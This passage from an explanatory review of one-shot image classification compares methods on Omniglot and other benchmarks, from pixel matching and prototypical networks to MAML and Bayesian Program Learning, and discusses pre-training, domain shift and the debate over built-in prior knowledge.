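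Because the number of candidates changes from episode to episode, average accuracy can't be compared with a single chance level. Triantafillou and colleagues recommend ranking the methods on each dataset and averaging the ranks, and also plotting accuracy against the number of ways and shots. An average rank shows which method did better, but not whether any of them did well. Each episode draws its classes from one dataset, so a system never has to distinguish between classes from different datasets, such as a bird and a mushroom.

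### Which benchmarks researchers still use

*Rethinking Few-Shot Image Classification* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2020) called for rethinking the few-shot benchmarks after a simple classifier built on good features beat the specialised methods of the time. Researchers still use these benchmarks. *DVLA-RL* (2026) describes miniImageNet, tieredImageNet, CIFAR-FS and CUB as widely adopted and reports results on all four, and *Depth-guided Geometric Adaptation for Few-shot Image Classification* (2026) uses the first three.

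It is less clear how widely Meta-Dataset is used. By 2021, researchers had extended it with three more datasets, according to *Cross-domain Few-shot Learning with Task-specific Adapters* (2021). But it isn't among the eight benchmarks in *DVLA-RL* or the five in *Phase-Aware Spatial-Frequency Fusion for Few-Shot Fine-Grained Image Classification* (2026), which does include CUB.

Scores from different years aren't necessarily comparable just because they come from the same benchmark. Matching networks had an early 1-shot score of 43.6% on the 2017 split of miniImageNet. *Depth-guided Geometric Adaptation for Few-shot Image Classification* lists the same method at 65.6%, with a 12-layer network in place of the original four layers. Even a close repeat of an experiment may give a different score. *A Novel Lightweight Multi-Scale Branching Encoder for Few-Shot Image Classification* (2026) reports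 scores for prototypical networks on miniImageNet that are 1.1 points below the published figure with one example per class and 2.1 points below with five.

The gap on CUB is larger. Prototypical networks scored 50.5% with a four-layer backbone and one example per class in Chen and colleagues' tests, but *Phase-Aware Spatial-Frequency Fusion for Few-Shot Fine-Grained Image Classification* gives 64.8%. Cropping may be part of the reason. CUB marks each bird's position with a box, and researchers can either crop the photograph to that box or use the whole picture. Triantafillou and colleagues used the whole picture and noted that this makes the task harder.

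## How systems classify from one example

Two systems can get the same score while using the single labelled example very differently. Many convert it to a list of numbers, store the list and compare each query with it, without changing their weights (the numbers a network learns in training). Others adjust their weights slightly in every episode, and BPL searches for a program that could have drawn the example. The methods below are ordered roughly from least to most learned structure. All except BPL have scores on the 2016 between-alphabet test.

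### Comparing pixels

The simplest method requires no training. It treats each 28-by-28 image as a list of 784 pixel values and gives the query the label of the support image with the most similar list. Vinyals and colleagues measured similarity by the cosine, which is the sum of the pixel-by-pixel products of the two lists, divided by the product of their lengths. A list's length here is the square root of the sum of its squared values. The cosine is 1 for identical images and 0 for images with no ink in common.

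This method got 26.7% right on the 20-way test with one example per class. Its weakness is that it ignores how far apart two marks are. Suppose ink counts as 1 and paper as 0, and the support image is a vertical line one pixel wide and 20 pixels tall. The same line drawn one pixel to the right shares no ink with it, so the cosine is 0. A horizontal line of the same length that crosses the original shares one pixel with it, so the cosine is 1/20. The method would therefore rate the horizontal line as the better match.

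Even systems without any training can score well above that 26.7%, and Zou and Kurtz report 84.2% for one on similar trials. On the harder original test, Lake and colleagues report 61.2% accuracy for a measure of the distance between the marks in two centred drawings.

### Features from an ordinary classifier

Comparing a trained network's outputs can work better than comparing pixels. Vinyals and colleagues trained a convolutional network, which slides small filters over an image to detect local patterns such as edges, to name the characters in the training set. Its four filtering stages reduce an image to 64 numbers, and a final layer converts these into a score for each training character. Because the final layer has no scores for the test characters, the researchers removed it and compared images by the cosine similarity of their 64 numbers. Accuracy on the 20-way test rose to 69.5%.

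When the single example arrives, the network converts it into 64 numbers, and the system stores these with the label. No weights change.

The network learned these features for another purpose, which is probably why they are not better. During training, the 64 numbers only have to let the final layer separate the characters in the training set, and that layer can weight some numbers heavily and others not at all. Training does not require two drawings of an unfamiliar character to have a high cosine similarity.

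Vinyals and colleagues also tried fine-tuning, which means adjusting the weights on the support images (20 of them in a 20-way 1-shot episode) before classifying the queries. They warned of "massive overfitting", in which a network fits its few examples too closely to work on new ones, but their networks had strong safeguards against it. Fine-tuning raised the score to 70.6%, or to 72.9% when they also trained a new final layer on the 20 images instead of comparing cosines. With five examples per class, fine-tuning raised the score from 89.1% to about 92%.

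### Siamese networks

A Siamese network trains on a task closer to the one in the test. It receives two images and has to decide whether they show the same character. The same network processes both, so each image becomes a list of numbers in the same way. *A Survey of Deep Meta-Learning* (2020) gives the rest of the calculation. Let dᵢ be the absolute difference between the two lists at position i. Then

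similarity = σ(α₁d₁ + α₂d₂ + … )

where σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and the α values are further weights that the network learns. A large negative α makes a difference at that position count heavily against a match.

For example, suppose the lists have only two numbers, with α₁ = −3 and α₂ = −0.5. If a query differs from support image A by 0.2 in the first position and 2.0 in the second, the sum is −1.6 and the similarity is 0.17. If it differs from support image B by 1.0 and 0.4, the sum is −3.2 and the similarity is 0.04. The system picks A even though its total difference from the query is larger, because most of that difference is in the second position, which counts less.

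Training on pairs also yields many examples from a modest collection. The 1,200 training characters of the 2016 version have 24,000 drawings in total, not counting rotations. These form about 288 million pairs, of which 228,000 show the same character twice.

In the test, the system compares the query with every support image and copies the label of the most similar one. It keeps only a list of numbers from the single example. Vinyals and colleagues' version scored 88.0% on the 20-way test. They trained it on pairs but compared the network's outputs by cosine similarity, without the learned α weights, so the score doesn't quite measure the full method.

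### Matching networks and the 2016 scores

Deciding whether two images show the same character differs from picking one character out of 20. Vinyals and colleagues started from the principle that "test and train conditions must match" and trained their matching networks on episodes, adjusting the weights to make the correct label of each query more probable given the support set.

The system classifies a query by a weighted vote. Write x for the query, xᵢ for a support image and yᵢ for its label. The prediction is

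ŷ = Σ a(x, xᵢ) yᵢ

where a(x, xᵢ) is the weight of that image's vote. To calculate the weights, the system takes the cosine c between the query's list of numbers and each support image's list, and applies a softmax, which turns any set of scores into positive shares that add up to 1:

a(x, xᵢ) = exp(c(x, xᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(c(x, xⱼ))

With one example per class, each class has one vote, so the system picks the class whose support image has the highest cosine. With more examples, the class with the highest total vote may not contain the closest image. If class A has one example with a cosine of 0.9 and four with a cosine of 0, while all five examples of class B have a cosine of 0.3, the exponentials of these cosines add up to 6.46 for A and 6.75 for B. The system therefore picks B, even though the closest image belongs to A.

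The formula also limits how much of the vote one example can receive. Cosines lie between −1 and 1, so even a perfect match against 19 exact opposites would get only 28%. This doesn't change which class wins, but it keeps the training loss from getting close to zero.

Matching networks scored 93.8% on the 20-way test. The table shows 20-way scores for the four methods with one and five examples per class, and with fine-tuning on the single examples. Every method compares examples by cosine similarity.

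| What the system compares | One example | Five examples | One example, with fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 26.7% | 42.6% | – |
| Features from an ordinary classifier | 69.5% | 89.1% | 70.6% |
| Features from a Siamese network | 88.0% | 96.5% | 88.1% |
| Features from a matching network | 93.8% | 98.5% | 93.5% |

The ordinary classifier and the matching network use the same four-stage design to produce their 64 numbers, and with one example per class they choose in the same way. The 24-point difference between them must therefore come almost entirely from training, which gives the matching network better features to compare, at least for this kind of task.

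The advantage over classifier features varies by dataset. In the MNIST test where matching networks scored 72%, Vinyals and colleagues reported 70% for a Siamese network and about 63% for the classifier's features. On 5-way miniImageNet with one example per class, matching networks scored 41.2%, classifier features 36.6% and pixels 23.0%. The advantage shrinks to about nine points on MNIST and five on miniImageNet. On Omniglot's original test, a different ordinary classifier did about as well as an episode-trained network, as the earlier comparison showed.

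Extra examples also narrow the gap between methods. With five per class, classifier features score only nine points below matching networks on Omniglot, so one-shot scores differ widely partly because a single example provides so little information when the features are poor.

Vinyals and colleagues designed an extension in which the numbers for each image depend on the rest of the support set. If two support images look very alike, for instance, the network can represent them in a way that emphasizes their differences. The weights still don't change. The extension made no difference on Omniglot, but on miniImageNet it raised the 1-shot score from 41.2% to 44.2%. Snell and colleagues objected that it processes the support set as a sequence, which imposes an order on images that have no order.

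### Prototypical networks

With several examples per class, a system can also average them and compare the query with the average. Prototypical networks do this. For class k with support set Sₖ, the prototype is

cₖ = (1 / |Sₖ|) Σ f(xᵢ)

where f(xᵢ) is the list of numbers for support image i and |Sₖ| is the number of images in the set. If three examples have the embeddings (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, −1), their prototype is (0, 0). With a single example, the prototype is just the embedding of that example.

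The probability of each class comes from a softmax over negative squared distances:

p(k | x) = exp(−‖f(x) − cₖ‖²) / Σⱼ exp(−‖f(x) − cⱼ‖²)

Consider a 3-way episode with embeddings of two numbers, prototypes at (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 3), and a query at (1, 1).

| Prototype | Squared distance to the query | exp(−squared distance) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1² + 1² = 2 | 0.1353 | 95.2% |
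| (4, 0) | 3² + 1² = 10 | 0.00005 | 0.03% |
| (0, 3) | 1² + 2² = 5 | 0.0067 | 4.7% |

The system gives the query the label of the prototype at (0, 0). Because the distances go into an exponential, a prototype that is moderately further away gets almost none of the probability. If the network doubled every coordinate, the squared distances would be 8, 40 and 20, and the probability of the first class would be above 99.99%. Training can therefore make the predictions more or less confident by stretching or shrinking the embeddings, which it can't do with the cosine formula above.

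Cosine similarity would not help classify the query in this episode, because the prototypes at (4, 0) and (0, 3) both lie at 45 degrees to the query and so tie. It is also undefined for a point at (0, 0), which has no direction.

Snell and colleagues showed that the calculation amounts to building the last layer of an ordinary classifier on the spot. Multiply out the squared distance, and one of the terms, the squared length of the query's embedding, is the same for every class and cancels. What remains for class k is

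2cₖ · f(x) − cₖ · cₖ

This is a set of weights (2cₖ) applied to the query's features, plus a constant. In the worked episode, the three classes score 0, −8 and −3, which gives the same probabilities as before. Storing the example as a vector is therefore mathematically equivalent to writing a new row of weights, and neither involves search or gradual adjustment. *A Survey of Deep Meta-Learning* says that such methods "learn" new tasks only in a non-standard sense, because they rely on comparisons and leave the network unchanged.

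On the 2016 test, prototypical networks reached 96.0%, about two points more than matching networks. With one example per class there is nothing to average, so averaging can't explain the gap. Snell and colleagues point out that the two methods are equivalent in this case if they use the same distance measure. However, the methods used different distance measures and training. In experiments on miniImageNet, squared distance did substantially better than cosine distance, and training on 20-way episodes did better than training on 5-way episodes, even though the test was 5-way. Snell and colleagues think larger episodes help because having more candidates forces the network to make finer distinctions.

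The choice of distance matters even more when there are several examples. Their average is the point with the smallest total squared distance to them, so it is a natural summary of a class if the system measures squared distance. This reasoning doesn't apply to cosine distance.

Snell and colleagues also trained a version that computes the prototype of a bird species from a description of the species rather than from images, then classifies photographs in the same way. This is zero-shot classification, since the support set contains no examples.

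### MAML: adjusting the weights

Model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML) changes the network when the example arrives. Ordinary training repeatedly adjusts a network's weights in the direction that reduces its errors, and normally needs far more than one example per class. Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017) kept this method in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, but looked for starting weights from which one or a few adjustments would be enough.

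The method has two loops, one inside the other. Call the starting weights θ. Training goes like this:

1. The program draws several episodes from the background set.
2. In the inner loop, it makes a copy of the network for each episode and adjusts the copy on the support set. With a single adjustment, the new weights are θ′ = θ − α∇L(θ). Here L is the error on the support images, ∇L (the gradient) gives the direction in which that error rises fastest, and α is the size of the step.
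3. It measures the error of each adjusted copy on the queries of its episode.
4. In the outer loop, it changes the starting weights so that the adjusted copies would have made smaller errors: θ ← θ − β∇ΣL(θ′), where L is now the error on the queries and β is another step size.
5. It discards the copies and draws new episodes.

At test time, only the inner loop runs. Each episode starts from the same θ. The system updates the network in a few steps using the labelled examples, then classifies the queries with the result.

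MAML's network has one output for each class number, and the class each number stands for changes from one episode to the next. The network therefore can't do better than chance on average until it has adjusted to the support set.

An experiment with sine waves shows why a network's starting weights matter. Finn and colleagues gave a small network a few points from a wave and had it predict the rest. The wave's height and horizontal position varied from task to task. A network trained in the usual way on all the waves together couldn't adjust to a new one from so few points, because different waves had different outputs for the same input. With MAML's starting weights, the network could fit a new wave from five points. When all the points came from one half of the range, it still predicted the shape of the other half reasonably well. It had learned in training that the curves were periodic,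 so the points only had to determine the new wave's height and position.

Step 4 takes a lot of computation because the program has to work out how changing the starting weights would alter the adjustment that follows, which means taking a gradient through another gradient. Finn and colleagues also tried a shortcut that ignores this effect and uses only the gradient at the adjusted weights. On 5-way miniImageNet, the shortcut scored 48.1% with one example and 63.2% with five, compared with 48.7% and 63.1% for the full calculation. It cut the network's computing time by about a third.

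MAML scored 95.8% on 20-way Omniglot with one example per class, about the same as prototypical networks. Finn and colleagues cautioned that Omniglot scores might not be strictly comparable, because they didn't have the splits that earlier researchers had used. *Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?* (Raghu, Raghu and colleagues, 2019) reports 93.7% for a rerun of MAML, so a two-point gap between MAML and another method is weak evidence that either is better.

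The design of the network can matter more than the method of adjustment. In 5-way episodes, MAML scored 98.7% with a convolutional network and 89.7% with a plain one that had no filters. Comparing it with the memory-augmented network in the same table, which had no filters either and scored 82.8%, is fair only for the lower figure. (Memory-augmented networks put the example in a separate store that they can read from later, so their weights stay fixed in the test.)

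Raghu and colleagues found that, on photographs, nearly all of the useful change from the few steps was in the final layer. Tenenbaum and McCoy (2026) took a different approach in *Linking Rapid Learning to Compositional Structure in Neural Networks*, using MAML to prepare a network for learning simple sequences. Each task was to produce two numbers in alternation, such as "5 42 5 42". They adapted copies of the network to several tasks, then added and subtracted the complete sets of weights. The weights for the pair 1 and 5, plus those for 2 and 6, minus those for 2 and 5, gave a network that alternated 1 and 6, a pair it had never trained on.

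Such sums worked much less reliably when the network had started from random weights or from ordinary pre-training. So, at least for these sequences, the outer loop had found a convenient starting point and also arranged the directions in which the weights move, so that the same change in the task produced roughly the same change in the weights. Tenenbaum and McCoy worked with sequences built from two interchangeable parts, and handwritten characters may not divide into such parts as neatly.

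### BPL: inferring a drawing program

Of these systems, Bayesian Program Learning (BPL) uses the most prior knowledge of how characters are made. It treats an image of a character as the result of pen movements and tries to recover those movements.

The model gets its stock of movements from the pen recordings of the background set. Lake and colleagues cut each recorded stroke wherever the pen paused, which gave about 55,000 short movements. They sorted these by shape and size into 1,250 types, called primitives. Five control points define each primitive's curve.

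To generate a new character, the model samples the number of strokes, and the number of movements in each stroke, according to their frequencies in the background set. It then samples the primitives one at a time, each depending on the one before, so sequences that are common in real alphabets, such as right angles, come up often.

Finally, it sets where each stroke begins relative to earlier ones. A stroke can begin at the start of an earlier stroke, at its end, somewhere along it, or independently of it. In a capital T, for example, the upright begins along the crossbar. Lake and colleagues estimated from programs fitted to background characters that 50% of strokes begin along an earlier one, 34% independently, 11% at its end and 5% at its start.

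These choices make up the program for the character. Each time the model runs the program to produce a drawing, it varies the curves, their sizes and the points where strokes meet. It may also shift or rescale the whole character before it lays ink along the path. Drawings of the same character therefore share a program and differ because of this variation.

In a one-shot test, the model has to work in the opposite direction, from an image to a program. An enormous number of programs could produce any given image, so BPL uses a search:

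1. It thins the lines of the drawing to a width of one pixel and marks the points where lines end or fork.
2. An imaginary pen traces the lines at random until it has covered all of them. At a fork it tends to go as straight as possible. Lifting the pen counts as much as a turn of 45 degrees, and going back over a line counts as much as a turn of 90.
3. The model repeats this until it has 150 possible ways to draw the character, or 100 different strokes.
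4. It divides the strokes into primitives and scores each result. A program scores well if it reproduces the image and if its parts are common in the background alphabets.
5. It fine-tunes the most promising programs, adjusting their curves and trying other stroke orders and directions, and keeps the best five.

For a plus sign, the pen would usually draw one line straight through the crossing, lift, and draw the other. The search would also find less natural versions, such as four short strokes out from the centre or two right angles that touch at their corners.

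To classify a query, the model takes the five programs for a support image and refits each to the query. It keeps the program fixed but can adjust details that vary between drawings, such as the exact curves and positions. The score is high if at least one program can account for both images without more variation than the model has learned to expect. In an example from Lake and colleagues, the matching test image scored −646 and two others scored −1,276 and −1,794. These are log probabilities, so even a difference of ten would be large.

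The model also does the reverse, fitting programs for the query to the support image. Let S be the support image and Q the query. By Bayes' rule, P(Q | S) equals P(S | Q) × P(Q) / P(S), and P(Q) is the same for every candidate. With a perfect search, P(Q | S) and P(S | Q) / P(S) would therefore rank the candidates identically. Because the search is only approximate, BPL multiplies the two, which worked better in pilot tests. Dividing by P(S) is necessary because a very simple support image, such as a single straight line, is fairly probable whatever the query looks like.

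BPL's learned settings don't change during this process. It gains only a handful of programs from the single example, which it can also use to draw the character again. Classification may not need all of BPL's components, since a version that Lake and colleagues ran without the learned preferences for particular strokes made almost as few errors as the full model.

The method also takes a lot of computation. A single query with 20 candidates requires about 200 rounds of fitting, because each image has five programs and the fits run in both directions. A prototypical network processes each of the 21 images once and compares the results.

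## What the system learned before the single example

Before a system classifies a new character from one example, it has usually trained on thousands of drawings of other characters. Omniglot has 20 drawings of each character, so the number of training drawings is 20 times the number of training characters.

| Background set | Characters | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Five alphabets (two versions) | 136 or 156 | 2,720 or 3,120 |
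| Original, 30 alphabets | 964 | 19,280 |
| 2016 version | 1,200 | 24,000 |
| Original with rotations | 3,856 | 77,120 |
| 2016 version with rotations | 4,800 | 96,000 |

In each trial of the original test, a system gets 20 support images. If it trained on the original background set, it has already seen 964 other images for every one of those. The largest set in the table has more images than the 60,000 on which the leading digit classifiers trained in 2000, and those were the systems that one-shot learning was supposed to improve on. (Only 24,000 of the 96,000 are separate drawings. The rest are rotated copies.)

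The counts measure training only approximately. Lake and colleagues trained their simple convolutional network on 17,352 images, 18 drawings of each character, and held out two more per character to check its progress. Networks that train on episodes see the same drawings many times, over what Lake and colleagues put at tens of thousands of episodes.

Among the photograph benchmarks, miniImageNet has 64 training classes of 600 images each, or 38,400 images in all, and the training part of tieredImageNet has roughly 450,000. When a model is trained on a web-scale collection, it is much harder to say how many of the training images were relevant.

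### Why unseen characters are still familiar

The background set doesn't contain the test characters, so a system can't memorise the answers. But people copied all the characters on the same web page, mostly with a mouse, and every drawing is a dark line on a white square.

A network that has trained on 964 Omniglot characters has had the chance to learn how lines wobble when people draw with a mouse, how much two people's copies of one shape tend to differ, and which differences usually mean a different character. For example, an extra stroke often does, but a slight slant doesn't. A single example can't teach this because it doesn't show how the next person will draw the character.

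Galan-Cuenca, Saval-Calvo and Gallego (2026), in *Are We Really Doing Few-Shot Learning?*, argue that separating the classes isn't enough and that the domain matters too. By a domain they mean, roughly, a source of images with its own look and subject matter. They adapt a relation from the theory of transfer between domains:

test error ≲ training error + ½D + λ

The training error is the system's error on episodes from the domain it trained on. D measures how far apart the two domains' images are after the network embeds them. λ is the lowest error that any single way of classifying could achieve across both domains.

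A standard benchmark takes its training and test classes from one collection, so D should be small even if the researchers separate the classes carefully. If the system trained on photographs of birds and the test used handwriting, D could be large. The relation is only a guide here because, as Galan-Cuenca and colleagues point out, the classical results don't directly cover tests with new classes.

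Whether this familiarity is a problem depends on the use. The benchmark closely matches the situation of a library that has labelled thousands of characters and wants to add a few more. But a hospital with five labelled scans of a rare condition may not have thousands of labelled scans of similar conditions to train on first, because data are often scarce for the whole domain.

### Training on five alphabets

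Shrinking a system's background set is one way to test how much the system depends on it. Lake and colleagues chose two smaller sets of five alphabets each. Both include Latin and Greek. The first adds Korean, Early Aramaic and Balinese, and the second adds Japanese katakana, Sanskrit and Tagalog. They retrained BPL and the simple convolutional network on each set in 2015, and did the same with prototypical networks for their 2019 review. The table shows error rates on the original within-alphabet test.

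| System | 30 alphabets | Five alphabets, first set | Five alphabets, second set |
|---|---|---|---|
| BPL | 3.3% | 4.3% | 4.0% |
| Simple convolutional network | 13.5% | 24.0% | 22.3% |
| Prototypical networks | 13.7% | 30.8% | 29.3% |

With the training set cut to some 3,000 drawings, BPL's mistakes in 400 trials rose from 13 to 16 or 17, which is still about the human rate. Prototypical networks' mistakes rose from about 55 to about 120. That error rate is only eight to ten percentage points below the 38.8% of Lake and colleagues' baseline, a measure of distance between marks that involves no training.

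Some of the networks' trouble may be technical. With 30 alphabets, Lake and colleagues stopped training the network that learns from episodes when its progress on held-out characters stalled, but with five they trained it for a fixed 200 rounds. They also had to drop any alphabet with fewer than 20 characters, which would be a bigger loss from five alphabets than from 30. For the convolutional network, they switched to a smaller design that did better on the one-shot task. So the gap between the two kinds of network in the last two columns isn't good evidence that training on episodes needs more data. It is harder to find a technical explanation for why both did much worse with five alphabets. The Siamese network has no published result with five alphabets, but informal experiments by one of the researchers suggested up to twice as many errors.

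It would be easy to read the table as showing that BPL learns from less. But BPL gets more out of each background character, because it receives the pen recordings as well as the images. It also starts with the general scheme of strokes, joins and ink that Lake and colleagues built in, and the background set supplies only the particulars, such as which movements are common. With five alphabets, BPL had a stock of 350 movements instead of 1,250. (Two settings for the thickness and spread of the ink carried over from the larger set, but this can hardly have mattered.)

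Lake and colleagues also tested BPL with parts of it disabled, and the results suggest why it needs so little background. Without its learned preferences for particular movements, sizes, positions and connections, its error rate was only 3.5%, or one more mistake than the full model made. Tripling the variation it expected between drawings of the same character raised the error rate to 11.0%, and allowing only one stroke per character raised it to 14.0%.

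For classification, then, BPL hardly needs its large stock of movements. It needs the built-in idea that characters have several parts, and a realistic estimate of how much drawings vary, which takes only a few numbers. Five alphabets are probably enough to estimate those numbers. This helps explain BPL's small loss, but it also means that "about 3,000 images" seriously understates the information BPL had before the test.

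BPL's drawings also remained fairly convincing with fewer training alphabets. When it trained on the first set of five, judges could tell its new examples from human drawings 52% of the time, the same as when it trained on 30. With the second set, they could do so 57% of the time, slightly but reliably better than guessing.

### Pre-training on something else

Five alphabets are still handwriting, from the same collection as the test. Galan-Cuenca and colleagues, at the University of Alicante, wanted to know what happens when the earlier training uses a different kind of image, or when there isn't any. They used eight datasets: Omniglot, miniImageNet, CIFAR-FS, handwritten Greek characters, Egyptian symbols, characters from a Korean text, music notation and medical scans. They ran matching networks, prototypical networks and relation networks on them under three main conditions:

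- **No pre-training.** The network starts afresh in each episode and trains only on the support set.
- **Same-domain pre-training.** The network first trains on other classes from the same dataset, as in the standard benchmarks.
- **Other-domain pre-training.** The network first trains on one of the other seven datasets.

The tests had five candidates, or 20 where the dataset had enough classes, and one, five or ten examples of each. Pre-training lasted 4,000 episodes, as did each test. The researchers repeated everything five times with different random seeds.

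Averaged over the datasets, same-domain pre-training raised accuracy by 33.41 percentage points over no pre-training, and other-domain pre-training raised it by 23.75. Pre-training on another domain therefore gave most of the benefit. Galan-Cuenca and colleagues call the difference of almost ten points an "optimistic bias" in the standard benchmarks.

The advantage of same-domain over other-domain pre-training varied a lot between datasets. On Omniglot, the other three sets of characters and symbols, and the music notation, same-domain pre-training added between 37 and 46 points, far more than other-domain pre-training. On the photographs, it added only 13.43 points on CIFAR-FS and 9.97 on miniImageNet, two or three points more than other-domain pre-training. Both of these datasets consist of everyday photographs, but each can count as an "other" domain for the other, which may have narrowed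 the gap a little.

On Omniglot with five candidates and one example of each, same-domain pre-training gave 62.3% accuracy. Pre-training on the seven other domains gave an average of 43.4%, with scores up to 27 points below the same-domain result. With 20 candidates and five examples of each, same-domain pre-training gave 61.7% and the other domains averaged 53.8%. But the other domains ranged from 45.5% to 72.6%, so the best beat Omniglot's own background set by almost 11 points.

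That last result suggests that the same domain isn't always best. A likely explanation is that Omniglot has only 20 drawings of each character, while the Greek collection has an average of about 1,500 per character. Across all dataset pairs, the number of images per class in the source dataset was one of the better single predictors of how much pre-training helped, although the correlation was modest (0.37).

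All these accuracies are far below the usual ones. Matching networks scored 98.1% on 5-way 1-shot Omniglot in 2016, compared with 62.3% in this study. The researchers shrank every image to 40 by 40 pixels, which must lower the scores on miniImageNet, where 84 by 84 is standard. It can't explain the low Omniglot scores, since most researchers shrink those drawings even further, to 28 by 28. Training for 4,000 episodes instead of tens of thousands probably explains more. The study is therefore useful for comparing conditions, but not for the level of any one score. Even the differences between conditions might change with fuller training, because a network at 98% has little room to improve.

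Results from Meta-Dataset give some independent support for the size of the gap. On its Omniglot part, prototypical networks scored almost 20 points lower when they were trained only on ImageNet, which is close to the Alicante gap of 19 points on 5-way 1-shot Omniglot.

The "no pre-training" condition shows how little neural networks can learn from a handful of images when they start from random weights. Programs that compare shapes directly, such as the rubber-sheet method of Yu and colleagues, also use no background set, yet they do far better than these networks did even after pre-training.

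Galan-Cuenca and colleagues report several further results that bear on what the earlier training contributes:

- **Labels hardly mattered.** In one label-free method, the program treats every image as a class of its own and makes the support examples by slightly rotating, cropping or blurring it. With some further training on the support set, this gave an average gain of 27.71 points, against 27.97 for pre-training with labels. A count of labelled images can therefore miss relevant experience.
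- **Extra training on the support set helped mainly after a change of domain.** It added 7.69 points on average after other-domain pre-training and 1.37 after same-domain pre-training. With one example per class, it added 3.80 points in the first case and took away 0.45 in the second.
- **Twenty candidates were harder to transfer to than five.** The average gain from other-domain pre-training was 23.64 points with five candidates and 10 with 20, where it was negative on the photographs. (These two figures don't combine to give 23.75 in any obvious way, so the averages presumably weight the datasets differently.)
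- **The choice of source mattered.** The best other domain beat the worst by 11.2 points on average. The researchers combined several measures of similarity into one score for choosing a source in advance, and its choice was typically within 1.37 points of the best. They seem to have developed and judged the score on the same pairs of datasets, so it may do worse on new ones.

Other-domain pre-training gained 33.40 points with extra training on the support set and the best source for each dataset, picked in hindsight. Same-domain pre-training gained almost the same, 33.41 points, without the extra training. The ten-point "bias" is therefore an average over good and bad choices of source. Someone with no labelled data in the right domain could lose much less or much more.

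### How much prior knowledge is fair

Everyone in this debate accepts that a system needs some prior knowledge, but they disagree about how much and about whether it should come from data or from the designer. A useful comparison is the prior knowledge of the participants behind the 4.5% human benchmark error rate. They were adults in the United States whom Lake and colleagues recruited online. Presumably nearly all of them could read and write the Latin alphabet, and they had spent decades looking at objects and handling pens.

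Lake and colleagues want systems to train on little data and to start with assumptions like those people bring. They object to class augmentation because rotating 30 alphabets makes the training even less like a person's. They are more accepting of slightly distorted images, which they regard as a stand-in for the human visual system's tolerance of such changes.

Five alphabets are clearly closer than 30 to the number of scripts a personknows, but they aren't closer to human experience in the number of examples, since any adult has seen far more than 20 drawings of the letter A. The pen recordings also look reasonable by the standard of human experience, because people learn to write as well as to read, but they make BPL a poor comparison for networks that received only images.

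Most of the criticism came in 2017, in commentaries on *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016), in which Lake and three colleagues made the broader case for such built-in knowledge. They had also criticised a neural network that draws new Omniglot characters for needing extensive pre-training. Botvinick, Barrett and colleagues at DeepMind, where the matching networks were also developed, replied in *Building Machines that Learn and Think for Themselves* (2017). They asked why knowledge that a designer installs should be preferable to knowledge that a network learns. BPL's designers had seen a great deal of handwriting, and in that sense BPL depends on their own "pretraining".

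This seems right, and it is a problem for anyone ranking systems by the number of images they trained on, because that count leaves out the designer's experience. The five-alphabet result is still informative. BPL's built-in part was the same with 30 alphabets as with five, so the comparison shows how little training data the learned part needs.

Botvinick and colleagues also made a practical argument: Lake and colleagues could write down a good model of pen strokes, but it would be hard to do the same for Japanese cuisine or ice skating. The network that draws Omniglot characters can also learn to produce faces, without any change to its design. Botvinick and colleagues did accept general built-in assumptions, such as the one in convolutional networks that a pattern is the same wherever it appears in an image. Their argument is about which approach will scale, and a score on Omniglot can't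 settle that.

In another commentary, *Building on prior knowledge without building it in*, Hansen, Lampinen and colleagues asked where people's built-in knowledge would come from. Evolution might explain innate knowledge of some things, but writing is too recent for that. They think people acquire such knowledge through general-purpose learning, and that one-shot learning is the visible result of slow learning on a larger problem, as in meta-learning.

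The point about evolution applies to alphabets, but less clearly to what BPL has built in, because seeing lines and junctions and planning hand movements are much older than writing. The slow learning in these networks also doesn't look much like a childhood. Hansen and colleagues conceded that people probably don't often face explicit one-shot classification problems, and suggested more natural training tasks, such as following written instructions or responding to a teacher's comments. On their view, a large background set is legitimate in principle, but 4,800 classes of characters, three-quarters of them rotated, are a rather odd example.

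Davis and Marcus (2017), in *Causal generative models are just a start*, argued that Lake and colleagues had underestimated how much knowledge people use. They held that human vision draws on geometric, physical and other knowledge as well as a theory of how an image came about. If so, BPL's model of the pen covers at most one part of the knowledge that participants brought to the task. The experiments on BPL are partly consistent with this, since it could still recognise characters after losing nearly all its learned preferences about strokes.

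In their reply, *Ingredients of intelligence*, Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2017) described part of the disagreement as nature versus nurture and said they would rather move beyond it. Two years later, the Omniglot review called BPL's strong assumptions about parts and causes controversial, "but so far necessary" for learning from a small background set. Yu and colleagues' rubber-sheet program weakens that claim because it did well with no background set and no model of strokes, though it does assume that two drawings of a character are bent versions of each other. Learning from so little data may well require some built-in knowledge, but not necessarily knowledge of how people draw.

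### Starting from one drawing

The strictest position is that one-shot learning should mean one example and nothing else. Zou and Kurtz hold this view and built their method, Abstracted Gaussian Prototypes, to see how far this approach could go. They argue that researchers should find out what a system can do without pre-training before assuming that pre-training is necessary. They also argue that a simple system's successes and failures are easier to trace to their causes, and that extensive earlier training avoids the difficulty the task is supposed to pose.

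Their program works like this:

1. It treats each inked pixel of the support image as a point and fits ten overlapping blobs to the points. Each blob is a Gaussian, densest in the middle and fading outwards, and covers roughly one piece of the character.
2. It draws extra points at random from the blobs, which gives a fuller version of the character that allows for some variation.
3. It does the same for the query, then scales and centres the two versions. It also tries the query with small shifts and rotations.
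4. It counts how many pixels in each version have a partner close by in the other.

The similarity score is the number of matched pixels (the smaller of the two versions' counts) minus 1.4 times the total number of unmatched pixels in both versions. If each version covers 200 pixels and 180 in each are matched, 40 are unmatched and the score is 180 − 56 = 124. If only 150 in each are matched, 100 are unmatched and the score falls to 10. The heavy penalty comes from a psychological theory in which differences can count for more than shared features when people judge similarity.

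The table sets the program's accuracy beside that of a simple baseline, which averages the distances between corresponding points.

| Test, one example per class | Guessing | Point-by-point distance | Abstracted Gaussian Prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-way, any alphabet | 20% | 34.5% | 95.1% |
| 5-way, one alphabet | 20% | 31.2% | 86.6% |
| 20-way, any alphabet | 5% | 19.3% | 84.2% |
| 20-way, one alphabet | 5% | 8.9% | 71.0% |

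Zou and Kurtz also used the blobs to make 500 versions of each given character, trained a small network on those alone, and had it produce new drawings. Twenty judges picked out the network's drawings 52% of the time overall, which is close to guessing. They did slightly better, at 57.5%, when the network had to draw new examples of one given character.

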